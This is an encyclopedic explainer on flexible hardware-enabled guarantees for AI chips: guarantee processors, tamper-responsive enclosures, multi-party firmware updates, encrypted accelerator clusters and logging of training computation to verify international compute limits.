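# Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: secure enclosures and updatable rules for AI chips

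## What are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure beside a second, much smaller processor. That processor could sign statements about what the chip had done, or block work that broke a rule. The parties in charge of the rules could change them long after the chip left the factory. The founding texts date from 2024, and their main purpose is to let states make agreements about AI that each of them can check.

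Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. Each wants proof that the other is complying, since a state that holds back alone may fall behind. A foreign inspector could check by reading a data centre's logs, but could also learn from them how its owner builds good models. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn that this much openness could compromise national security and even speed up the AI race by passing technology from one rival to the other.

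An inspector trusted by both sides could look at everything and report only whether the limit had held. Within one country, a cloud provider might do that job, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. There is probably no body that all the major powers would trust with such authority. The flexHEG is a machine meant to do the inspector's job instead. Rival companies face the same problem on a smaller scale.

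### The hardware and its signatures

The chip is an accelerator, a processor for the large parallel calculations of AI, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use thousands of accelerators together. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the accelerator and holds the data it is working on, including the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network interface controller links the accelerator to machines elsewhere in the data centre. Large training runs depend on this link because each accelerator does only a tiny share of the work.

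A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI accelerator. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, ideally from the path that data must take into and out of it (an interlock). Accelerators are proprietary and very complex, so a suspicious government would find it very hard to confirm that one had no hidden functions. The guarantee processor can be far simpler, and its designers could publish every detail without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. It might hold one accelerator or a whole rack of them.

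What the guarantee processor checks depends on its firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components. The scheme therefore needs a way to control which firmware the device accepts, and it uses public-key signatures to do this. A signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot forge a signature. Under secure boot, a device checks its firmware's signature each time it starts and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Usually only the manufacturer holds the signing key, but a flexHEG could recognise several keys held by parties that do not trust one another.

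A device with its own private key can also sign statements about its identity, its software or what it has done. These signed statements are called attestations. In confidential computing, the processor keeps a program and its data in an encrypted area that even the machine's operator should be unable to read, and attests to the software running there. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the flexHEG an improved and extended form of confidential computing.

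The extension addresses two gaps. Petrie and Aarne noted that in 2025 Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. An attacker with physical access to the hardware can, for instance, disturb the voltage at the exact moment of the secure boot check so that unsigned firmware passes. Attestation alone also doesn't prevent the owner from running another program without it. The enclosure is meant to keep the attacker's tools out, and the guarantee processor's control over the accelerator addresses the case where the owner chooses not to attest.

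### One device in use

When a flexHEG powers up in a cluster that is training a language model, secure boot checks its firmware. Its guarantee processor then exchanges encryption keys with the guarantee processors of neighbouring flexHEGs, so that anyone tapping the cables between them sees only scrambled data. As the accelerator works, the guarantee processor counts its floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure how much computation went into a model. It attaches the count to each result it passes on.

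When training ends, the guarantee processors combine their receipts. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations, training took X + Y + Z in total. The processors sign only a vaguer statement derived from that total, that training took fewer operations than the limit L. The owner gives the signed statement to the other state, which checks the signature and learns that training stayed under the limit, without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design.

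Some months later the parties agree on a lower limit. Programmers write new firmware, and the parties that approve of it sign the file. If the device recognises five approvers and requires three, its guarantee processor accepts the update once three of the five have validly signed it. This is k-of-n approval, with k = 3 and n = 5. The file can arrive by any route, so a data centre with no internet connection can still receive it. An owner who dislikes the new limit might not install the update. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that devices could require an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator if none has arrived.

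If someone drills into the enclosure, the drill changes the electrical resistance of a conductive mesh in the walls. A detection circuit senses the change and erases the secrets inside, including the private key for attestations, so the device can no longer produce valid ones. The circuit has a battery in case the attacker has cut the power. A stricter design would also destroy the accelerator, perhaps by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses on the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the whole circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that no one can trigger it remotely.

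### Proof, rules, commitments and licences

The same hardware can support quite different political arrangements, depending on its firmware and who holds the keys. In the mildest arrangement, the device only proves claims, and its owner knows what it is proving and to whom, and can decline. The chip does not block forbidden training runs. If a state breaks the agreement or stops offering proof, the other parties decide how to respond, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

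Enforced rules go further, because the guarantee processor holds a ruleset and blocks any operation that would violate it, such as merging two intermediate results whose combined computation would exceed the limit. The ruleset would generally be the same for everyone. If updates need signatures from several states, no government can rewrite the ruleset alone or withdraw suddenly. A state with its own chip industry could still withdraw gradually by going back to making accelerators without guarantee processors, but Aarne and Petrie expect the others would have time to react.

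A binding commitment is a ruleset that an owner imposes on its own devices for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. Other parties can verify that it is in force. Two rivals can therefore promise the same restraint, each on condition that the other does, without an outside body making rules for them. Because the restraint could lapse when the period ends, Petrie and colleagues propose that participants renew well before then. A failure to renew would serve as a warning while the old commitment still held.

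An operating licence gives discretion back to some authority. The device needs a signed, time-limited permission, either for particular actions, such as very large training runs, or for any use at all. The authority can act on facts that no chip could observe, such as a failed audit. Licences are designed to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop command. Whoever issues the licences has something close to a remote off-switch for individual users, which is much more power than a common ruleset gives. A baseline ruleset can soften this power by permanently permitting a minimum of computing, even after a licence or ruleset expires.

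### Covert and overt adversaries

The enclosure's required strength depends on who might attack it. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Petrie and Aarne use Volkswagen as their model case, where dozens of employees helped make technical modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. An AI company under domestic regulation would be in a similar position, and fear of whistleblowers would probably keep the number of conspirators small. A state can assign hundreds of specialists to an attack, but it too has to avoid discovery for as long as it claims to be honouring a treaty.

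A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows signs of intrusion that an inspector can find, can be enough against adversaries of this sort. It need not be perfect, because anyone who wants a large secret cluster has to open many enclosures, and each one gives random inspections another chance to find the damage. This approach assumes that inspectors can get to the devices and that nothing disastrous happens before they do.

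An overt adversary breaks the rules openly, so the risk of leaving broken seals does not deter it. A state that has renounced its treaty might have thousands of experts search its own accelerators for an attack they can repeat across the whole fleet. The enclosure must therefore be tamper-responsive, meaning that it senses the intrusion and disables the accelerator before the attacker can get past the guarantee processor. This makes it much harder to guarantee what a data centre will do next year, when its owner may have changed its mind, than to prove what it did last month. Model theft also requires an immediate response, since opening one device may be enough to expose the weights.

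In all of these cases, Petrie and Aarne require that circumvention cost most actors more than they would gain by it, not that the device be unbreakable. This standard is sensible but hard to apply at present, because they think nation-states can likely defeat the best existing enclosures, and they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

### From the original idea to the 2025 definition

The concept came from David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a researcher who in 2024 was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He imagined a device that would enforce a public, internationally agreed ruleset by itself, with no software bugs and no way to physically break into it. It would never need to report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The ruleset would also limit its own updates, so that no later version could, for example, require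 the device to send information to a government.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, called for research on the idea. It required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers have as much freedom as possible to change the rules without new hardware. According to the memo, such a device could make central chip registries, tracking of chips' locations and even human inspections unnecessary.

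The interim report by Petrie and colleagues, dated 23 August 2024, developed a possible design. Much as in the earlier description, a quorum of parties would sign the ruleset and the device would enforce it. The report ruled out "phoning home", which means sending information without the owner's permission and review. Both 2024 texts call the guarantee processor by its earlier name, "secure processor".

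In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) described the bargain in terms of information security. The owner should be able to trust that no authority can use the device to read the owner's data (confidentiality) or interfere with it (integrity). The authorities would control only availability, meaning that they could prevent certain computations from running, and only under policies they had disclosed. He wanted those policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough for an emergency, and he still wanted updates that could irreversibly narrow the range of future policies.

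Two months later, Dalrymple co-authored a report that judged much of this out of reach, at least for early versions. ARIA commissioned the report, which has three parts. Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical and international parts.

Petrie and colleagues raised several doubts in the overview. Searching a computer system for weaknesses requires the same computation whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them, so a chip cannot detect the difference. Many safety properties of advanced models are also not defined precisely enough for an automatic check that would withstand a determined cheat. Some information therefore has to go to an authority. Complete trust in tamper protection would be unjustified before it had been widely used, so early devices would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a registry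 of the devices' locations, although the memo expressed the hope that a registry would be unnecessary. Petrie and colleagues also thought that states might see an internationally binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and that limits on future rules were most likely infeasible for now.

So they widened the definition. A flexHEG still had to be transparent, updatable and able to perform its basic functions without contacting a remote server. But enforcing rules became optional, so a device that only helps its owner prove claims now qualified. They concluded that this more limited use, perhaps with binding commitments added and no forced updates, was probably the best way to achieve the spirit of the original. A claim that flexHEGs are feasible may therefore refer to a device that meets the 2025 definition but falls well short of what the memo demanded.

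More recently, employees of AI companies have asked for tools of this general kind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. The signatories say the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace automated AI development, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They start from the same problem as the flexHEG proposal, which is that competition presses each company and country not to slow down alone. However, the letter does not mention chips or endorse any particular mechanism.

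## How does the guarantee processor watch and control the chip?

A guarantee processor needs readings that the accelerator's owner cannot fake and a way to stop the accelerator. Whether it has both depends mostly on where it sits in the machine.

### On and off the data path

If the guarantee processor is a separate part that reads the accelerator's activity over a cable or a circuit board, the owner has physical access to that connection. A small device spliced into it could report a modest, permitted job while the accelerator works on a forbidden one. The forbidden job would still run normally because its data travels by another route.

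Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the interlock, which sits on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. An owner gains nothing by sending false data through the interlock, because the accelerator then works on the same false data. The interlock can also stop the accelerator by no longer passing it data. The accelerator could continue working on whatever was already in its memory, but it could not fetch more or exchange results with the rest of a training run.

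The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. It monitors the inputs, the outputs and which devices the data came from, so engineers can design it with little knowledge of the circuits in between. Accelerator designers would have to share fewer secrets, and engineers could adapt the interlock to a new accelerator more quickly. Traffic between accelerators also reveals more than the activity of any one of them. A single accelerator in a huge training run appears only to be multiplying matrices, but the flow of data shows whether a thousand accelerators are working on one model or on unrelated jobs. That difference matters for a rule such as a limit on total FLOP.

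The accelerator's inputs and outputs do not prove that it did the computation its owner declared. The guarantee processor could test this by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the blocks that do the arithmetic) on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. That is only about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, but it is a lot for a security processor.

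The main drawback of an interlock is that it has to keep up with the data passing through it. If it is too slow, it holds up the whole cluster, whereas a slow passive sensor misses some data. Engineers may also have to redesign the interlock whenever links get faster. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor access to a buffer on the data path and control of the encryption circuits there, and leave the rest of the high-speed networking to ordinary hardware. In an easier version, the processor only reads the buffer.

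Measurements from off the path are still useful as a cross-check. Power consumption is hard to falsify without physical modifications, and one existing flexHEG prototype relies on high-resolution power readings. To fool several independent sensors, an owner would have to keep all the false readings consistent.

### Where it could sit

The table compares six positions, based mainly on the assessments by Petrie and Aarne. PCIe is the standard connection for plugging cards and drives into a server. A device connected this way can use direct memory access to read the accelerator's memory without going through the server's main processor.

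| Position | Data it can see | Difficulty of spoofing | Manufacturer's help | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Internal state, instructions, memory | Highest, as signals stay inside the chip | Essential | Only by new firmware on processors already there |
| Separate chiplet near the die | Traffic on whichever path it joins | High if it is on the path | Essential | No |
| Memory stack | Everything read from or written to memory | High, as the part is buried under the memory | Essential, from memory makers too | No |
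| Network interface controller | Traffic to other machines; memory by direct access | High for network traffic, lower for memory reads | Moderate; data centre operators must cooperate | Yes |
| Server management module | Power and board data; possibly memory | Low, as it is off the main path | Limited | Yes |
| PCIe slot | Memory by direct access | Low, as reads cross several other components | Some, to permit the reads | Yes |

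Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator die offers the best security and the best view of the chip's activity. It also prevents thieves from diverting chips before the processor is added, because the factory makes both at once. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes this approach furthest. It proposes building many redundant security blocks into the accelerator, each of which checks that a licence is authentic, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one. These blocks need only standard circuit components.

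New circuits take a long time to reach data centres, however. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to all the leading designs. Older accelerators would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. New firmware could be deployed much faster. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU for management tasks, some of which have full access to the chip, including its memory controllers. But the manufacturer would have to sign the firmware, and the cores are part of the proprietary chip, which outsiders find hard to check.

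A memory stack is a less obvious place to monitor the chip. High-bandwidth memory consists of layers of memory chips on a base die, which connects them to the accelerator (Electronic Design, *HBM4 and SPHBM4*). *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the stack. It would observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots, and recheck random parts of a computation without relying on the accelerator die to report accurately. Several leading accelerators use the same memory standard, so one design could serve them all. But the chiplet would have to handle about 3 terabytes (TB) per second on an H100, far more than crosses the network, and there is very little space next to the accelerator.

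The management module and the PCIe slot are the easy options. The module, which manages the server's power and security, plugs in and out, and replacing it barely affects performance. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 Blackwell GPUs, have eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be free. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read GPU memory over PCIe, but as of April 2025, not when its confidential computing is switched on. The readings could be false in either position, for the reasons given above.

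### The case for the network controller

Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller is the most promising component for outsiders to modify. It is on the main path between machines, so it is a true interlock for that traffic. Modern controllers such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handle up to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). They are typically simpler than a server's main processor, so an attacker has fewer potential weaknesses to exploit. Operators can also replace them, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems.

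The precedent is Amazon's Nitro system, which moves security-sensitive work onto a network card and so keeps different customers' virtual machines apart. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, Amazon designed Nitro to shut out its own staff as well, and an outside party has verified this. Nitro is good evidence that a network card can act as a security boundary across a huge cloud business. It is weaker evidence that one would work under a treaty, because Amazon both makes the card and owns the data center, while under a treaty the data center's owner is the party that might cheat.

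Not all of the GPUs' traffic passes through the network controller. Inside an NVL72, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link, through separate switches that bypass the controller. The GPUs get instructions from a processor in the same tray, and a different network connects the rack to the internet and to storage. A guarantee processor on one network card is therefore not on the "only path" into each accelerator. The argument about the interlock holds only if the secure enclosure surrounds the rest of this equipment, perhaps the entire rack, and guarantee processors guard every connection that crosses its walls.

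Within such an enclosure, the controller could still use direct memory access to check what the accelerators were doing. Petrie and Aarne don't settle how easily an attacker could misrepresent a whole workload by faking those memory reads while keeping the network traffic genuine. They also expect that large cloud companies, which have their own network hardware and procedures, would face considerable costs in switching to a flexHEG version.

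### Forming an encrypted cluster

Because the guarantee processors control the keys that protect data on the cables between them, they also decide which accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, and gives each device's unique identifier.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the devices it has to send to.
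3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its private key and may also check that the sender has approval.
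7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

The session key is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. Symmetric encryption is much faster than public-key encryption, so the devices use public keys only to get started. A device that is missing from the map never receives a session key, so it can't decrypt the data. An agreement could use this to confine a training run to a fixed number of accelerators. Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data they carry, and they would need their own guarantee processors because they have to decrypt the data first.

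In the centralised form of step 3, the guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance system to send data to the devices on its list. The system replies with a certificate and the public keys, and it may limit the bandwidth or the time. Every operator could then be required to report its cluster before starting work. Petrie and Aarne think this transparency could help international coordination, but it is hard to reconcile with the original hope that devices would never have to report to anyone.

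In the decentralised form, each device looks up the keys in its own table. No authority learns about the cluster, but everyone depends on whoever compiled the table, usually the manufacturer. A false entry could admit a device with no working guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring flexHEG production publish its own table, so that anyone can check the tables for discrepancies.

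Each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients. AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators, and with one key the sender has to encrypt it only once. If 10,000 devices all had to talk to one another, they would need 10,000 session keys, instead of about 50 million if each pair had its own. But a symmetric key lets every recipient write messages as well as read them. An attacker who breaks into one device gets the keys of all the devices that send to it, and can then read their transmissions or forge new ones in their names. As a partial remedy, a sender could occasionally use its private key, which it never shares, to sign a digest of what it has sent. Recipients would discover the forgeries at the next signature, but the attacker could still read the data.

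### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a common method that both hides data and shows whether anyone has altered it. With a 256-bit key, the AES part puts each byte through 14 rounds of about 4 operations, which they round to 50. The check for alterations adds about half as much again, making 75 operations per byte. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second, so the share of its computing power that encryption would take is

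share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

For NVLink, at 900 gigabytes (GB) per second, this gives 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15), or 3.4%. The next table shows the same calculation for other connections.

| Traffic | Speed | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| Network controller at 1,600 Gb/s | 200 GB/s | 0.8% |
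| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Network controller at 800 Gb/s | 100 GB/s | 0.4% |

Petrie and Aarne mistakenly use the memory's speed in their printed PCIe calculation, but their answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.

The two network rows are closest to 2026 equipment. Petrie and Aarne want a flexHEG controller to encrypt 800 or 1,600 Gb/s, or at least to have a clear path to those speeds. Even 1,600 Gb/s needs only 15 trillion operations per second, which is 0.8% of an H100's arithmetic and a smaller share of any accelerator that does more. The percentages for memory and NVLink won't necessarily fall, because those connections also get faster with each generation. For an accelerator with twice the H100's arithmetic and twice its NVLink speed, encrypting NVLink would still take 3.4%.

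These are order-of-magnitude figures for computing power, energy or board space. In practice, dedicated circuits would do the work and may be more efficient. Delay need not be a serious problem, since AES-GCM lets the hardware prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, then combine it with the data in a single quick step. The sender must give each message a number that is never used again with the same key, because a single repeat could let an attacker infer secret key material.

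Current hardware does some of this. Network controllers commonly encrypt data as it passes through, and Amazon encrypts traffic between its cloud machines. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe traffic for confidential computing on a single GPU, though this adds some delay. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this kind of design as leaving data unencrypted only inside the accelerator's private memory. If an accelerator lacks such support, or the operator does not use it, data travels from the main processor unencrypted, an approach they warn is "not airtight". As of April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell GPUs might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic, but had published no details. Encryption looks manageable at the network controller, where much of the hardware exists, and considerably more demanding at the memory.

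### Checking only some of the traffic

If an interlock is too weak to encrypt everything, it could authenticate a random selection of the traffic. In the version Petrie and Aarne describe, two devices privately agree on a symmetric key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks carry a real authentication code. The other blocks carry a fake code that looks real to anyone without the key. The receiver checks a random portion of the real codes. If one block in N has a real code, the cryptographic work falls by a factor of N.

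An attacker on the cable doesn't know which blocks the receiver will check. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99% chance of going undetected. That chance falls to 37% (0.99^100) for 100 altered blocks and below 1% for 500. This protects well against someone who wants to rewrite much of the traffic, but very poorly against someone who needs to change only one number. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always authenticate the most important blocks, such as those that carry FLOP counts.

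The encryption circuit should probably run all the time, because if it switched on only for the real codes, its power use would reveal which codes were real. An attacker might also experiment on a spare flexHEG by altering blocks and watching for a reaction. To make this harder, a device that finds a discrepancy could wait a somewhat unpredictable time before slowing down.

The greatest loss is confidentiality. The data travels unencrypted, so anyone who taps the cable can copy it, including model weights. An accelerator outside the approved group can also read it, so this scheme cannot confine a training run to a fixed set of devices as encryption can.

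### Trusting the guarantee processor

A state that accepts this device on its accelerators may fear that a rival has hidden a function in it for spying, sabotage or getting around the rules. The published design might contain a deliberate flaw, or the factory might make something different.

Open design helps with the first problem. Petrie and colleagues recommend an open-source block that manufacturers could use as a separate chip or copy into a larger one, perhaps by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open-source designs for the security core that a machine relies on when it starts up. Aarne and Petrie also mention seL4, an open-source operating system kernel. They prefer such projects to commercial security modules, whose makers work to tight deadlines and usually plan for less capable attackers. However, the open projects tend to have few resources.

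Publishing the design might not be enough to expose a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states review the design together and make its designers justify each choice, or that they develop a new one together.

The parties also have to know that the firmware on the device matches the code they reviewed. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds for confidential computing, where each party can build the program independently and compare the results.

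There is no equally convenient test for a chip. Inspectors can take a random sample, strip the chips down and compare electron microscope images with the design. Puschner, Kison and colleagues tried this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team imitated factory tampering by making small changes to the design files, and another searched for the differences without knowing where they were. According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the second team found 37 of the 40 differences, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the standard building blocks of a chip's logic. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features.

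Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that image quality only partly explains the gap, so better microscopes alone would not fully close it. In all four manufacturing processes, some cells look the same from the back of the chip but do different things, often exact opposites. These lookalikes were most common at 28 nanometres. By swapping such cells, the researchers designed a working backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor core, that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

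They also offer a remedy, which is for designers to identify the lookalike cells in advance and avoid them, with little effect on chip area or speed. This would suit a guarantee processor, because its designers could plan for inspection from the start. It does not cover a factory that makes subtler changes than swapping one standard cell for another. Inspection is also a reason to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip, which could use an older process with larger features. A block on the accelerator die has to share the accelerator's process, which is much finer than any that these researchers examined.

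Sampling has its own limit, because this inspection destroys the chip. If a factory alters one chip in 1,000, inspectors have to destroy about 3,200 to have a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip, even assuming that they always recognise it. If the factory altered half its output, they would find an altered chip almost immediately. As with broken seals on enclosures, random inspection is much better at catching large-scale tampering than at finding a few altered devices. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a method that leaves the chip intact and in place. The method shines infrared light through the back of the chip into a modified digital camera, but shows only the larger features. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues survey the existing methods and conclude that none is sufficient alone. They recommend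 several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral bodies to carry them out.

Another option is to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture, which gives the factory less to sabotage. Its quite uniform structure may make irregularities easier to spot, and auditors can publish and inspect the configuration. The same logic can also be arranged in many equivalent ways, so someone who plants a backdoor at the factory can't know which part of the chip will later do the sensitive work.

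Rival blocs could also avoid having to trust the same processor. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and every device contains both. If the two processors' outputs differ, the device locks, so a backdoor in one works only if the other has a matching one. Other countries could rely on the device if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie imagine the cost of the security hardware rising from perhaps 5% to 10% of the accelerator's, which they don't consider prohibitive.

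With redundant processors, a bloc could disable its rival's accelerators by deliberately making its own processor produce a mismatched output. A majority vote among three processors would prevent a single saboteur from doing this. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

The two supply chains would also have to be separate. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hidden malicious circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. If both blocs sent their designs to the same factory, much of the benefit would disappear.

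A more radical way to avoid a jointly trusted processor is to move the monitoring to the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device through which all traffic between the cluster and the outside world has to pass. The device sends the inspecting side only hashes, short digital fingerprints of the data, which the owner may later have to match with the original records. Each side uses processors that it trusts, and passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. Two redundant guarantee processors would need something similar to agree on a random session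 key.

This removes one difficult problem but creates others. The design works only if data can leave solely through the inspected connections, so someone has to watch the building for hidden transmitters and cables. It aims to keep the results of a forbidden computation from leaving unnoticed, but does not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an owner could still hide up to 40 megabits of data per second in the ordinary outputs of 200,000 fully occupied GPUs. That is enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days, unless inspectors can reproduce the outputs exactly or the device can remove the variation that hides the data.

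## What kinds of rule can it check?

The rule worked out in most detail is a cap on the computation that goes into a model. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* listed it as a possible rule, along with limits on dataset size and private checks that a developer had not used certain types of data. Regulators in Europe and the United States have used computation as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities.

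Counting the operations in a matrix multiplication is simple. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions, so *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* counts it as 2 × m × k × n FLOP. Establishing which operations went into which model is harder. An owner could claim that 80% of a data centre is serving users when all of it is training one model, or could present the stages of one long run as several unrelated short ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose attaching to all data a record of the computation that could have influenced it.

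### Counting across many accelerators

The interlock on each accelerator's data path keeps this record, in four steps:

1. The operator switches the accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock generates a new session identity and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. The count rises as the accelerator works. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every session that has contributed and the highest count it has received for each.
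4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. If a session is already in its own log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Without the reset, an accelerator could start from zero with a half-trained model still in its memory.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back.

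| Event | Separate entries | One running total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A holds "A: 2,000" | A holds 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B holds "A: 2,000, B: 1,000" | B holds 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A holds "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which makes 3,000 | A holds 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. The running total counts A's work twice, and the error would grow with every further exchange. To enforce a cap, the guarantee processor adds up the entries and blocks the work once the sum reaches the limit.

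The log includes everything that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. If an accelerator spent a week serving customers before joining a training run, the run's log would include that week's operations unless the operator reset the accelerator first. The log also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data on the cluster. European guidelines tell developers to include this computation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Petrie and Aarne concede that the log may miss work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning.

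During a long transfer, the accelerator might do more work after the log has been sent and include the results in the rest of the data. To account for this, the interlock could add an allowance to its count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It would also hold back incoming data until the transfer finished. The resulting error stays fixed because receivers keep the highest count from each source and don't add successive counts together.

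All of this depends on an accurate count at each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, reading its instructions or estimating from its power use. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes a test of an estimator based on power, memory use and traffic between GPUs. The estimator's median error was 10.4% on ordinary training runs and about 25% on runs designed to fool it, and in the worst case it under-reported by 41%. With a 41% under-report, a developer could put about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP into a model under a cap of 10^26. Regulators could allow for this by setting the cap lower, but that would also lower the limit for honest developers.

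### How large the log gets

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity and 12 for the count, so a million sources take up 28 megabytes (MB), which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. They consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

A 30 MB log is easy to store but may be hard to attach to every message. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's work on clusters of that size, reports that Nvidia's standard communication library split some of Meta's training transfers into chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes (KB). *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that messages range from 128 KB to 1 MB when a model runs across several machines to answer prompts. A 30 MB log is more than 200 times the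 size of the smallest of these messages. The messages are also frequent. In *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), generating 128 tokens of output took 127 times as many communication operations as reading the prompt.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the proposal, because chunks of a single transfer could share one log and smaller clusters have smaller logs. Singhania and colleagues used at most 128 GPUs, which would need a log of less than 4 KB. The problem arises when a very large cluster exchanges many small messages, which could happen in reinforcement learning, where a model generates huge numbers of answers during training. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators. The allowance for long transfers might also help, because if each interlock declared its next minute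 of work in advance, many small messages could go out before anyone needed a new log. Some such arrangement seems necessary with a million sources.

### Earlier computation hidden in outside data

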